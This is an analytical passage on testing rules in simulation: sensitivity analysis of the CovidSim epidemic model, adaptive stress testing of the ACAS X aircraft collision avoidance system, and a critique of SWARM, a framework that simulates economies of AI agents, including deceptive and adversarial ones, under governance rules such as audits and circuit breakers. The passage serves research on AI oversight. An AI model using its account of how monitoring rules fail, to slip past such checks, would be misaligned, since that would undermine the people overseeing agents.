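A table in *Report 9* shows how policies can interact. It covers policies that end after three months (four for distancing by the over-70s) and are not restarted. With an R0 of 2.4 and the lowest threshold for starting the policies, closing schools and universities alone cut total deaths by 2 per cent. Isolation, quarantine and distancing for the over-70s together cut them by 49 per cent. Adding closures to those three measures shrank the reduction to 29 per cent, a difference of about 100,000 more deaths.

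Rice and colleagues found the same reversal and explained it. With schools closed, fewer young people catch the virus during the first wave, so fewer are immune when schools reopen. Infections then surge among the young and are still widespread when the over-70s stop distancing, and a third, deadlier wave follows.

Someone who tested each measure separately against doing nothing would have concluded that closures help a little. In the combination, closures raised the reduction in peak demand for intensive care beds from 67 to 69 per cent, so they would have looked useful there too if judged only by their effect on hospitals. The effect also depends on the stopping rule. Under the thermostat policy, which brings measures back whenever cases rise, adding closures to isolation, quarantine and general distancing cut deaths from 85,000 to 8,700 at an R0 of 2.4 and an "on" threshold of 60.

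### Dividing up the variance

Global sensitivity analysis is designed to detect interactions like this one. It starts by treating each uncertain parameter as a random variable with a stated range, so the outcome, Y, also varies. The variance of Y, written Var(Y), is the average squared distance of Y from its mean.

The first-order index of a parameter Xᵢ is the share of the variance that it explains by itself:

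Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

To calculate it, we hold Xᵢ at one value and average the outcome over all values of the other parameters. We repeat this for every value of Xᵢ, then divide the variance of these averages by the total variance.

The total index also counts every interaction in which the parameter takes part:

Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | all parameters except Xᵢ)] / Var(Y)

To calculate the total index, a modeller fixes every parameter except Xᵢ, measures how much the outcome still varies, averages that variance over the possible settings of the fixed parameters, and divides by the total variance. A parameter with a total index of zero has no effect anywhere in the tested range, so a modeller can safely fix it, but one with a first-order index of zero may still have an effect. Statisticians call both quantities Sobol indices.

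Suppose R0 is 2.4 and a government has two measures, each of which cuts transmission by 40 per cent if people comply and does nothing if they don't. One working measure leaves R at 2.4 × 0.6 = 1.44, and two leave it at 0.86. Let Y be 1 if the epidemic still grows and 0 if it shrinks. A one-at-a-time sweep that starts with neither measure working gives Y = 1 every time, so both measures look useless, as the audit chance and the fine did in the fishery.

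Now let each measure work or fail with equal probability, independently of the other. The four equally likely outcomes are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.75 and a variance of 0.1875. If the first measure fails, Y is always 1. If it works, Y averages 0.5. The variance of those two averages is 0.0625, so

S₁ = 0.0625 / 0.1875 = 1/3

and by symmetry S₂ is also 1/3. The missing third is the interaction. For the total index, fix the second measure instead. If it fails, the first makes no difference and the variance is 0. If it works, Y is 1 or 0 depending on the first, with a variance of 0.25. The average of these is 0.125, so

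T₁ = 0.125 / 0.1875 = 2/3

which is the measure's own third plus the interaction. The two total indices add up to more than 1 because both include the interaction.

These shares depend on both the model and the assumed ranges. If each measure worked nine times in ten, the first-order indices would rise from 0.33 to 0.47 without any change to the model. Whoever chooses the ranges therefore has a good deal of influence over which parameters appear to matter.

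### Nineteen parameters out of 940

Edeling and Crommelin, mathematicians at the Dutch research centre CWI, carried out such an analysis of CovidSim with colleagues in Britain and Poland. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, had commissioned the work. Many of the 940 parameters were irrelevant, such as those for vaccines that did not yet exist. With advice from Ferguson's team, the researchers chose 60 to vary in exploratory rounds, and 19 of these had enough influence to be included in the final analysis.

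A full grid of 19 parameters at three values each would need 3¹⁹ runs, or more than a billion, and the team had a budget of 3,000 for each scenario. It used dimension-adaptive sampling, which spends runs where they seem likely to teach the most:

1. Run the simulation with every parameter at a central value.
2. Try further values of each parameter, and compare the output with the prediction of a simple formula fitted to the earlier runs.
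3. Keep the new runs where the prediction was furthest off, refit the formula and look for the next place to refine.
4. When the budget runs out, calculate the Sobol indices from the formula.

The method needs fewer runs because it uses very few on parameters with little influence. But it tries a combination of two parameters only after it has refined each of them separately. It could therefore miss a pair that matters only in combination, much as a one-at-a-time sweep does.

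The researchers analysed two scenarios, both with isolation, quarantine, general distancing and closures. In the strict one, R0 was 2.4, and closures and distancing started at 60 intensive care patients a week and stopped at 15. In the loose one, R0 was 2.6 and the thresholds were 400 and 300. R0 and the thresholds stayed fixed within each scenario, so the indices don't measure how much these settings matter.

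Three of the 19 parameters had the most influence on deaths. The latent period, between catching the virus and becoming infectious, mattered most in the first weeks. After that, the main influences were how much distancing reduces contacts and how long people with symptoms wait before isolating. Together, the first-order indices of these three parameters accounted for roughly half the variance in deaths in the strict scenario and two thirds in the loose one. All 19 first-order indices summed to a little under 80 per cent in the strict scenario and about 90 per cent in the loose one, leaving roughly 10 to 20 per cent for interactions between parameters.

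Two of the three concern the rules and how people follow them. This is a problem for someone testing a governance rule, because compliance with a measure that no country has tried for long is harder to estimate in advance than a property of the virus.

### Three times as uncertain

The team also compared the uncertainty in the simulation's inputs with the uncertainty in its predictions, measuring both by the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). This averaged 0.195 across the 19 inputs. For predicted deaths, averaged over time, it was 0.61 in the strict scenario and 0.39 in the loose one, so the simulation amplified the uncertainty by factors of about three and two.

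CWI's *Multiple simulations best for Covid-19 predictions* says the inputs were changed by up to 20 per cent, but some changes must have been larger. The team gave every value in a range equal probability, and a range of 20 per cent either side of the default has a coefficient of variation of only about 0.115.

The factor of three, which the researchers describe as an amplification of 300 per cent, isn't a sign of a fault in the code. Multiplying eight independent inputs, each as uncertain as the average one here, also gives a result about three times as uncertain as any of them. An epidemic compounds from one infection to the next, so small errors have many chances to multiply. The factor does show that a government can learn little from a single run with default settings.

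In the strict scenario, *Report 9* gave 8,700 deaths and the released version of the code gives 9,500. The average over the team's parameter settings was almost double that, with a long tail reaching five or six times the figure in the report. The published number was near the bottom of the 68 per cent interval, so most plausible settings led to more deaths. In the loose scenario, a single run with default settings reached 50,000 deaths after about 600 days, while other plausible settings reached that number in under 200.

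The UK's recorded deaths fell outside even these wide ranges. The strict scenario predicted far too few deaths. The loose one came closer, but its predicted deaths still rose too slowly at first. Thresholds estimated from data gave similar results. The researchers concluded that the epidemic must have begun earlier than Imperial had assumed, and that varying the parameters could not make up for a wrong scenario or for processes missing from the model.

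### What the modellers replied

The comparison with recorded deaths is harsh, as the researchers acknowledged. Ferguson and colleagues had not offered their March settings as a forecast of the coming months. None of the results above contradicts their main conclusion, that a country would need several measures at once. Rice and colleagues add that the report's policies did not include the lockdown Britain imposed.

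In *Coronavirus*, a Science Museum blog post, Highfield put the criticisms to Ferguson. Ferguson said the long tail is what one expects when a lockdown interrupts exponential growth. He agreed that the British epidemic was further advanced in mid-March than anyone knew at the time, and said the simulation follows the real course of events fairly well once it has the right timing. Up to 800 of the 940 parameters describe things like the population, household sizes and hospital demand, and without interventions the core of the model has only six or seven parameters.

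Rice and colleagues' results support him on timing, up to a point. They started their runs so that the simulation had about 15,600 deaths by 9 April, already more than the strict scenario's total for two years. The simulation then tracked the recorded deaths well, with the best fit at an R0 between about 3.0 and 3.5. The Imperial team had called the thermostat policy robust to uncertainty about R0, but they had tested values only up to 2.6, which probably left out the true one.

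Peter Coveney of University College London, who led the uncertainty study, was less impressed by such fits. He told Highfield that with so many parameters, one can almost make the model match any curve in hindsight. Rice and colleagues concede that changing other settings might have fitted the data as well, so their fit shows that the model can reproduce the first wave, but not that it does so for the right reasons. A prediction made beforehand is better evidence. Ferguson and colleagues wrote in March that infections would rebound if the measures ended, and by 5 November England was in a second lockdown. However, any model in which most people remained susceptible would have predicted a rebound.

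Coveney and Ferguson disagreed mainly about whether modellers already reported uncertainty adequately. Coveney wanted them to follow weather forecasters, who run a model many times with different inputs and give probabilities. Ferguson replied that his team's newer models represented key parameters as probability distributions, and that a government committee combined the output of five to ten models from different groups. Coveney thought this was not enough, because nobody had measured the uncertainty of each model before combining them. He credited Imperial with publishing its code, which made most of his team's analysis possible. Other models the government was using at the time were still closed to outsiders.

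## Searching for failures in aircraft collision avoidance

Researchers varied 19 of CovidSim's parameters to find out how far its predictions spread. To find out only whether a safety rule can fail, they could use an optimiser, a program that searches for settings that make it fail. In *Active Nonlinear Tests (ANTs) of Complex Simulation Models*, Miller (1998) used an optimiser to test World3, a well-known simulation of the world's population, industry and resources from 1900 to 2100. With World3's default parameters, growth overshoots what the planet can support and then collapses, as American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament* explains.

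Miller's optimiser was a genetic algorithm. It works much like the evolution in Axelrod's norms game, except that it copies model settings instead of strategies and is more likely to copy those that most change the model's conclusion.

An optimiser can find failures that a one-at-a-time sweep misses. Suppose a model's output is the product of twenty factors. Cutting one factor by 5 per cent lowers the output by only 5 per cent, so the sweep shows only small effects. Cutting all twenty lowers it by 64 per cent (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). If each factor is randomly 5 per cent too high or too low, all twenty are low together in about one run in a million. An optimiser finds that combination much sooner because it keeps each change that lowers the output and builds on it. Miller found that this kind of search could uncover small but powerful nonlinear effects in World3.

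If the parameter ranges are wide enough, an optimiser can probably make any model fail, and a conclusion that fails only at absurd settings may still be a good one. The search therefore needs a measure of how plausible each failure is. Engineers testing an aircraft collision avoidance system included plausibility in the score.

### Twenty seconds' warning

Large passenger and cargo aircraft in the United States and many other countries must carry equipment that warns pilots of a possible collision. The established system is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), and its successor is the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X). In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) searched for failures in prototypes of ACAS X while the US Federal Aviation Administration was still developing it.

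Both systems track nearby aircraft and advise the pilot to climb, descend or limit vertical speed, typically 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. The systems on two aircraft also exchange messages so that they don't advise both pilots to move in the same vertical direction. In this simulation, the advice is the governance rule and the pilots are the agents.

The engineers count a near mid-air collision as a failure, meaning that two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Under a standard climb advisory, the pilot should climb at 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second. The simulated pilot reacts after five seconds and then accelerates upwards at 0.25 g. From level flight, an advisory issued 20 seconds before the aircraft meet gains about 335 feet of height, but one issued ten seconds before gains only about 85 feet, which is not enough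 by itself.

Earlier warnings would be safer but would produce more false alarms, which ACAS X also aims to reduce. In one set of 293,101 simulated encounters, it issued 52 per cent fewer alerts than TCAS. In another set of nearly six million, near collisions occurred in 1.7 of every 10,000 encounters with ACAS X and 2.2 with TCAS. These figures come from simple random sampling. Lee and colleagues wanted to know what the remaining failures looked like.

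### An adversary that picks the seeds

Each simulated encounter advances one second at a time for up to 50 steps. A statistical model built from US radar data supplies random turns, climbs and speed changes for each pilot. When advice arrives, the pilot follows it exactly after a fixed delay, but the turns and speed changes stay random. Nothing else in the encounter is random once the starting positions are fixed.

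Adaptive stress testing uses a learning program, called the adversary, to choose the random events in a simulation. The adversary earns a high score when the collision avoidance system fails, so it has to find an unlucky sequence of events that the system can't handle. This is a sequential decision problem. As in a board game, each choice changes the position for the next one, and most of the score comes at the end.

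The Federal Aviation Administration supplied ACAS X as compiled software whose internal state can't be read. Lee and colleagues therefore had the adversary choose a random seed for each second of flight, and the simulator turned each seed into movements. The adversary returns to a promising moment by replaying the same seeds from the start. This requires a deterministic simulator, so the method would not have worked on the version of CovidSim that gave different output from the same seed.

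Nearby seeds don't produce similar movements, so the adversary cannot take a good seed and adjust it slightly. It can only remember which sequences worked well and branch off from them. It does this with a tree search:

1. Start the encounter and follow seeds already in the tree. Favour those with high average scores, but give a bonus to those tried less often.
2. Add new random seeds as visits accumulate. After N visits to a given moment, the tree may hold about 0.5 × N^0.85 seeds there, which is 25 seeds after 100 visits.
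3. On reaching a moment that is not yet in the tree, add it and finish the encounter with random seeds.
4. Score the encounter, update the averages along its path and save the path if its score is the best so far.

### Why likely failures score higher

The score of an encounter has two parts. For each second, the adversary receives the logarithm of the probability of the movements it chose. At the end it receives a fixed reward R if there was a near collision. If there was none, it loses points equal to the aircraft's distance d at their closest approach:

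score = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂) + … + log p(xₙ) + (R if near collision, −d if not)

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among the paths that end in failure, the most probable one scores highest.

Suppose two aircraft without a collision avoidance system approach head-on, one 600 feet above the other, and pass after 50 seconds. Every five seconds, the upper pilot stays level with probability 0.9, descends gently by 180 feet with probability 0.09, or dives 600 feet with probability 0.00001. Other moves make up the remaining probability. R is zero. The table lists scores for four possible paths, each a specific sequence of moves.

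| Upper pilot's moves | Height gap at passing | Log-probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays level throughout | 600 feet | −1.1 | −601.1 |
| One gentle descent | 420 feet | −3.4 | −423.4 |
| Three gentle descents | 60 feet | −8.0 | −8.0 |
| One dive | 0 feet | −12.5 | −12.5 |

The distance term guides the search before it has found any failure, since one gentle descent already scores better than none. The probability term ranks the three gentle descents above the dive because they are 90 times as probable. Without that term, both failures would score zero and the program would keep whichever it found first, even if that was the dive. The dive brings the aircraft closer together, but the score does not account for how bad a near collision is.

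### Failures with two and three aircraft

In the first experiment, Lee and colleagues drew 100 starting positions for two aircraft from the radar-based model and ran 2,000 simulated encounters from each. The search found a near collision for 18 of the 100 starting positions.

Several of these failures depended on the pilot's five-second delay. In one, ACAS X issued a climb advisory to the first pilot, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude before the pilot reacted, so the first aircraft began climbing from below the other. ACAS X reversed the advisory, but the pilot's delay in responding made the reversal too late to prevent a near collision 36 seconds into the encounter.

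The path had a probability density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. This figure is a product of densities for many continuous quantities, such as rates of turn, so it is useful only for comparing one path with another, not for estimating how often the encounter would happen. It also leaves out the probability of the starting position. In a later encounter where both aircraft only turned, Lee and colleagues could not tell how the aircraft would have got into their initial positions.

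In a few of the less worrying failures, an aircraft in level flight suddenly accelerated vertically towards another just as they were about to pass. Lee and colleagues think such manoeuvres are even rarer than their model implies, because the simulator left out the traffic alerts that real pilots receive before any advice to manoeuvre. The designers could have made ACAS X intervene earlier in case a pilot did this, but it would then have issued more alerts in ordinary flights.

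The second experiment used three aircraft, which started on a circle and headed for its centre. With 1,000 simulated encounters from each of 100 starting positions, the search found near collisions from 25. (The higher figure doesn't show that three aircraft are more dangerous than two, since the starting positions came from a different model and the search budget was half as large.)

One of these failures comes from the coordination rule. The systems exchange messages in pairs to settle which aircraft climbs and which descends. With three aircraft, one may receive conflicting messages from the other two, and it normally stays level while they go around it. But sometimes all three receive conflicting messages. They then all get the same advice and converge without gaining any vertical separation. Because the rule works for each pair, a test with two aircraft could never have revealed the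 problem. The ACAS X developers already knew about it, and both they and the TCAS developers were working on it.

Lee and colleagues also compared the tree search with plain random sampling on 100 two-aircraft encounters, giving both the same computing time on a laptop. The tree search found more near collisions the longer it ran, while random sampling found none at any of the time limits. This is strong evidence that the tree search beats random sampling, but random sampling is a weak baseline. Importance sampling, which makes rare events more common in the simulation and corrects for it afterwards, would have been a stronger one. Lee and colleagues discuss it but left it out of the comparison.

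### Where the new system does worse

A new collision avoidance system can be safer overall than the one it replaces and still fail where the old one succeeded. To look for such cases, Lee and colleagues ran two simulators side by side with the same seeds, one with ACAS X and one with TCAS. The adversary earned points for a near collision in the ACAS X simulator and lost points for one in the TCAS simulator. The adversary set a new seed every second, so the random draws in the two simulators stayed roughly aligned even after the aircraft began to fly differently.

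The team ran 3,000 search iterations from each of 2,700 starting positions and kept the ten best paths from each position, or 27,000 paths. Of these, 28 led to a near collision under ACAS X but not under TCAS. The team then swapped the roles of the two systems and found 39 paths where TCAS failed and ACAS X did not.

Lee and colleagues were reassured that this agreed with the random sampling, but the counts are weak evidence that ACAS X is safer. Paths from the same starting position resemble each other, so they aren't independent. The 28 failures came from ten starting positions and the 39 from 22. If both systems were equally likely to fail in this way, a split at least as uneven as 22 to 10 would occur about 5 per cent of the time. The counts also depend on how easily the search reaches each failure, which is different from how often it would happen in flight. The millions of randomly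 sampled encounters are much better evidence.

The search was more useful for showing how ACAS X and TCAS fail. ACAS X cuts false alarms partly by waiting longer to alert, which can be too late when an aircraft is climbing or descending very fast. In one encounter, an aircraft turned while climbing at more than 80 feet a second. ACAS X advised the pilot to level off, but too late, whereas TCAS advised both pilots earlier and kept the aircraft apart.

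TCAS had trouble when it reversed its advice. In one encounter, two aircraft approached almost head-on at the same altitude, and TCAS issued its advice just as they crossed. By the time the pilots responded, the advice was bringing them closer together. TCAS reversed it, but the aircraft crossed a second time before the pilots responded, and the reversed advice led them into a third crossing and a near collision. In the same encounter, ACAS X gave its advice slightly earlier and did not change it.

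The team judged all 28 ACAS X failures to be rare in operation and passed its findings to the developers. RTCA, a US aviation standards body, accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS in September 2018. Lee and colleagues say their results contributed to the case for certifying ACAS X.

### When the search finds nothing

In the first experiment, the search found no near collision from 82 of the 100 starting positions. Lee and colleagues could not tell whether none was possible from those positions or 2,000 iterations were too few to find one. Formal verification, which proves mathematically that a property holds in every case, can rule out failures, but it usually requires a simplified model of the system.

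Random testing that finds no failure still puts an upper bound on the failure rate. Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, estimated that New York's taxis had one critical crash per 134 million miles in 2015. If a self-driving car had critical crashes at that rate, the chance of none in three times that distance would be e⁻³, or about 5 per cent. Roughly 400 million miles without a critical crash would therefore support the claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the car is at least as safe as the taxis. This calculation doesn't work for an adversary that finds no failure in 2,000 attempts, because it doesn't choose encounters in proportion to how often they occur.

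How much an unsuccessful search shows depends on how likely it was to find a failure if one existed. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a failure exists. If the search would find an existing failure 80 per cent of the time, finding nothing lowers that chance to 17 per cent. If it would find one only 20 per cent of the time, the chance falls only to 44 per cent. One way to estimate the search's success rate is to plant known faults and count how many it finds. The three-aircraft coordination problem was an informal test of this kind, since the search found a flaw that the developers already knew about, but one flaw isn't enough to estimate a rate.

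Testers also cannot assume that a system that survives the hardest cases will survive easier ones. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) rejects this assumption for self-driving cars, after finding that eight autopilots lacked the properties that would justify it. An adversary that concentrates on extreme encounters could therefore miss a failure in an ordinary one. Testers have to measure coverage separately, meaning how much of the range of possible encounters the tests have explored.

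Mistakes in the simulator can also make the search find failures that would not happen in reality, such as those involving sudden manoeuvres that traffic alerts would discourage, or miss failures that would. The simulated sensors had no noise, and the pilots always obeyed the first advice after exactly five seconds and later advice after three. The search therefore could not find failures that begin with a pilot ignoring the advice or taking eight seconds to react. Stroeve, of the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, argues that studies of collision avoidance have generally given too little attention to sensor errors and differences between pilots, and uses simulations with more variable agents to account for both.

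### From one failure to a probability

Some of these limits come from the task the search performs. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) separates three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability that some failure occurs. Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failure, so it doesn't provide the probability estimate that certification needs.

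The answers can differ greatly. In the two-aircraft example, the most likely path to a near collision has a probability of 0.035 per cent. But the three gentle descents can come in 120 equally probable orders, so the total probability of a near collision is about 4.2 per cent.

Importance sampling can estimate that total. If we raise the probability of a gentle descent from 0.09 to 0.30 and lower the probability of staying level to 0.69, about 24 per cent of runs end in a near collision. Each of these runs is 5.8 times as common as it would be under the original probabilities, so it counts as 1/5.8 of a failure, and 24 divided by 5.8 again gives about 4.2 per cent. When failures are much rarer than this, the method can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. However, the estimate leaves out any type of failure that never appears in the sample.

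Another method, subset simulation, divides a rare event into less rare stages. An analyst might first estimate how often aircraft come within 2,000 feet of each other, then how often those encounters come within 1,000 feet, and then how often those become near collisions. If each stage has a probability of one in ten, the probability of a near collision is one in 1,000, and the analyst can estimate it without waiting for a one-in-1,000 event at any stage. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how companies test self-driving cars, reports that practitioners already use such methods but find them hard to apply when a scenario has many variables.

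*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) describes a single program that searches for failures, identifies the most likely one and estimates the overall probability of failure. The program fits a fast statistical approximation to the simulator's results and uses it to choose where to test next.

Mykel Kochenderfer, who also worked on the ACAS X tests, has since written a textbook with Katz and colleagues. *Algorithms for Validation* (Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, 2026) treats searching for failures and estimating their probability as parts of a longer process. It also covers reachability analysis, which works out every state a system could reach and so can show that a failure is impossible in the model, and runtime monitoring, which continues to check a system after it enters service.

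These methods can also let the adversary introduce observation errors. A talk at JuliaCon (2025), a conference on the Julia programming language, applied the textbook's algorithms to two aircraft on a collision course, where a series of such errors can mislead the controller. This removes the assumption of perfect sensors, but the modeller still has to decide how probable each error is. If the assumed errors are too small, the estimated probability of a collision will be too low, however many simulations are run.

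Stanford University's course on these methods, *Validation of Safety Critical Systems*, begins with fitting models to data and checking the fit. Checking the fit is easier for collision avoidance than for most governance rules that researchers test in simulation. ACAS X is new, but it gives pilots the same kinds of advice as TCAS, so investigators can compare the simulated pilots with records of how real ones responded to TCAS.

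## SWARM: sweeps and attacks on rules for a simulated agent economy

Economies of AI agents are so new that there is little real-world data on them, so people designing rules for them rely mostly on simulation. SWARM (System-Wide Assessment of Risk in Multi-agent systems), released in 2026, is an open-source framework for running such simulations. Agents propose interactions to one another, accept or reject them and earn points, while a designer switches governance rules on and off. The main experiments use scripted agents in seven scenarios, with five to ten agents in each. A run lasts 20 epochs of 15 steps.

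The results should be easy to repeat. A fixed seed always gives the same run, the developers list the five seeds they used for every setting, and the project's GitHub account, swarm-ai-safety, hosts a public collection of experiment runs. The results are harder to interpret, because several of them follow from how the developers wrote the equations or set up the comparisons.

### From signals to points

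SWARM treats the true quality of an interaction as hidden and estimates it from four signals: progress on the task, rework, rejections by a verifier, and engagement. A weighted sum turns these into a proxy score v̂ between −1 and 1. By default, task progress has a weight of 0.4 and the others 0.2 each. A sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, then converts the score into p, the probability that the interaction is beneficial:

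p = 1 / (1 + e^(−2v̂))

The number 2 in the exponent, which the developers call k, sets the steepness of the curve. Two of the main outcome measures are based on averages of p. Toxicity is the average of 1 − p over accepted interactions. The quality gap is the average p of accepted interactions minus that of rejected ones, so a negative gap means the agents are accepting the worse offers.

The two parties share an expected surplus S, and the interaction also does expected harm E to others:

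S = p·s⁺ − (1 − p)·s⁻

E = (1 − p)·h

Here s⁺ is the gain from a good interaction, s⁻ the loss from a bad one and h the size of the harm. Each party receives its share of S, minus the cost of any rules, minus a fraction ρ (rho) of the harm. The equation also includes payments between the parties and a bonus for reputation.

Suppose task progress is 0.8 and the other three signals are 0.3 each, all scaled so that higher is better. Then v̂ = 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.5 and p = 0.731. With the baseline values (s⁺ = 2, s⁻ = 1, h = 2, an equal split), the surplus is 0.731 × 2 − 0.269 × 1 = 1.193, or about 0.60 for each party. The expected harm is 0.538. Neither party pays any of it if ρ is zero, but if ρ is 0.3, each pays 0.16 and keeps 0.44.

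Because v̂ lies between −1 and 1, the sigmoid can only produce values of p between 0.12 and 0.88, so even a flawless economy has a toxicity of 0.12. Yet in the developers' own check of the weights, adversarial agents have an average p of 0.098 at the default weights and 0.034 when task progress has a weight of 0.8. The formula can't produce either number, so the code and its description disagree somewhere, and readers can't tell from the description which results this affects.

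In the same check, the average toxicity of honest agents varies with the weights. It is 0.32 if all four signals count equally, 0.26 at the default weights and 0.14 if task progress dominates. The project's page describes toxicity above 0.3 as a serious problem, so a population of honest agents would cross that threshold under equal weights but not under the other two settings. Honest agents rank above adversarial ones in all three cases, which the developers count as robustness, but a rule that acts on a fixed toxicity threshold also depends on the toxicity values themselves. The developers acknowledge that the conversion from signals to probabilities is uncalibrated and would need checking against human judgements.

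### Charging agents for harm

Economists have long proposed taxing activities that harm others, so that whoever causes the harm takes it into account. SWARM's developers tested this idea by raising the parameter ρ from 0 to 1, with five random seeds at each level.

| ρ | Toxicity | Welfare (total points) | Standard deviation of welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.3150 | 262.14 | 13.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.3150 | 229.18 | 11.76 |
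| 0.3 | 0.3150 | 163.24 | 9.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.3150 | 97.32 | 8.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.3150 | 31.38 | 8.64 |
| 1.0 | 0.3150 | −67.51 | 12.27 |

The charge appears to destroy the economy without making it safer because the scripted agents do not respond to it. For a given seed, they make and accept the same offers at every level of ρ, so toxicity cannot change. In the payoff equation, ρ multiplies the harm and appears nowhere else, so welfare must fall in a straight line as ρ rises. The welfare figures fit the line 262.14 − 329.65ρ to within 0.01 at every level. The standard deviations, which shrink and then grow again, are also what five fixed straight lines with slightly different slopes would give.

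The 30 runs therefore contain only five different histories. A researcher could have run each seed once, added up the harm and calculated the rest of the table by hand. The developers explain the mechanism correctly and list the agents' failure to react as a limitation. But the flat toxicity is an assumption of the model, so it isn't evidence about whether charging for harm works.

The top of the range also has a problem, because both parties pay the fraction ρ of the harm. Together they pay for it once when ρ is 0.5 and twice when ρ is 1. The published numbers fit the reading that both parties pay. Each interaction would then add 2 × 2 × 0.315 = 1.26 points to the slope, which implies about 262 accepted interactions. At an average p of 0.685, these would yield a surplus of 276 points, or 262 points after the 5 per cent tax that five of the seven scenarios levy. If only one party paid, the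 slope would require twice as many interactions, and the surplus would be about 552 points, far above the reported welfare.

At ρ = 0.5, the agents already pay for all the harm they do, and welfare is still 97 points. The economy produces more than it destroys, and welfare becomes negative only when the agents pay nearly 1.6 times the harm. The negative welfare at ρ = 1 therefore does not support the developers' conclusion that charging agents for all the harm they do makes the economy unsustainable.

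A charge could reduce toxicity if agents cared about their own payoffs. Ignoring taxes and reputation, the two parties together gain from an interaction only if

p > (1 + 4ρ) / (3 + 4ρ)

which is 0.33 with no charge, 0.60 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.71 at ρ = 1. Agents that turned down losing interactions would become choosier as the charge rose, and the average quality of what they accepted would rise with it.

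A companion experiment, built on Mesa, a toolkit for agent-based models, let the threshold for accepting interactions adapt. At ρ = 1, this cut toxicity by 34 per cent and raised welfare by 137 per cent compared with a fixed threshold. The developers also report that welfare recovered substantially once agents could learn to improve their quality after a rejection. So the main finding of the sweep reverses when the agents can respond, although these percentages come from a different simulation and depend on how the developers programmed the response.

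### Harm that welfare leaves out

At ρ = 0, the welfare total ignores harm to others. With the baseline values, an interaction with p = 0.5 adds 0.5 points to welfare while doing 1 point of expected harm. A population that makes many low-quality trades can therefore have a high welfare total despite the harm it does.

The project met this problem in a finding it calls the purity paradox, in which populations with only 20 per cent honest agents achieved 55 per cent higher welfare than entirely honest ones. SWARM's project page now describes this as a measurement artefact that disappears once ρ reaches 0.5. In a comparison of 21 configurations with ρ at or above that level, honesty came out 43 per cent ahead. Sweeping ρ exposed a fault in the outcome measure, whereas someone who ran only the default setting could have published the paradox as a discovery about honesty.

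### Does strict governance cost 40 per cent of welfare?

One comparison tested a package of strict rules: a 10 per cent transaction tax, a 25 per cent chance of an audit, a 15 per cent loss of reputation every epoch and a circuit breaker that freezes agents whose recent toxicity exceeds 0.35. Welfare was 108.50 points with these rules, 40 per cent lower than the 181.38 in a baseline scenario without them. Toxicity was 0.300 in both. The developers present the gap as welfare lost to the rules with no gain in safety.

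The two scenarios differ in more than the rules, however:

| | Baseline | Strict governance |
|---|---|---|
| Honest agents | 3 | 3 |
| Opportunistic agents | 1 | 2 |
| Deceptive agents | 1 | 1 |
| Adversarial agents | 0 | 1 |
| Gain from a good interaction (s⁺) | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Loss from a bad one (s⁻) | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Harm to others (h) | 2.0 | 3.0 |

The comparison is confounded because the rules are not the only difference between the scenarios. The strict scenario also has an extra opportunist and an agent that sets out to do damage. The rules may have had no effect, or they may have held toxicity at 0.300 in a population where it would otherwise have been higher.

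The developers' own single-rule sweeps are a better guide. They start from the strict scenario, as the shared figure of 108.50 shows, and change one rule at a time.

| Change to the strict scenario | Toxicity | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2996 | 108.50 |
| No tax | 0.2936 | 136.15 |
| No audits | 0.2985 | 111.89 |
| No reputation decay | 0.2922 | 117.72 |
| Circuit breaker loosened from 0.35 to 0.80 | 0.3265 | 146.99 |

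Loosening the circuit breaker raises toxicity by 0.027, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.011 to 0.042. (The standard deviations in the SWARM results use the number of seeds as the divisor instead of one less, which understates the scatter by about 11 per cent with five seeds. The interval corrects for this.) The circuit breaker therefore improves safety in this population but reduces welfare considerably. The other three rules reduce welfare and have little or no effect on toxicity.

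The 40 per cent figure may be roughly right by accident. If the four gains in welfare could simply be added together, the strict scenario without rules would reach about 187 points, and the package would reduce welfare by 42 per cent. But the gains may not be additive, since a tax takes more from an economy that no breaker is restraining. A run of the same seven agents, with the same payoffs and every rule switched off, would settle the question.

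Toxicity is also an average, so it doesn't reflect the volume of trade. If a rule cuts 200 accepted interactions to 100 of the same quality, total harm halves but toxicity stays the same. The strict scenario had considerably fewer interactions than the baseline. The lost trade lowers its welfare total, but neither measure reflects the harm avoided by losing that trade.

The audit result has a similar weakness to the sweep of ρ. Raising the chance of an audit from zero to 50 per cent changed toxicity by only 0.0013. The developers suggest either that a low audit rate already deters as much as audits can or that the penalties are too weak. The first explanation can't be right, because toxicity was just as low with no audits. A more likely explanation than the second is that no penalty could deter the agents, because their scripts don't take penalties into account.

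### A best setting from five points

The developers recommend a circuit-breaker threshold of about 0.35, where toxicity was lowest. A lower threshold makes the breaker freeze agents sooner.

| Threshold | Toxicity | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.3347 | 38.21 |
| 0.35 | 0.2996 | 108.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.3327 | 143.88 |
| 0.65 | 0.3265 | 146.99 |
| 0.80 | 0.3265 | 146.99 |

The dip at 0.35 is too deep to be luck, but the sweep tested only five thresholds, so the true minimum could be anywhere between 0.20 and 0.50. A threshold of 0.40 might give the same toxicity with more welfare. The results are identical at 0.65 and 0.80, so the breaker presumably does no more at one threshold than at the other.

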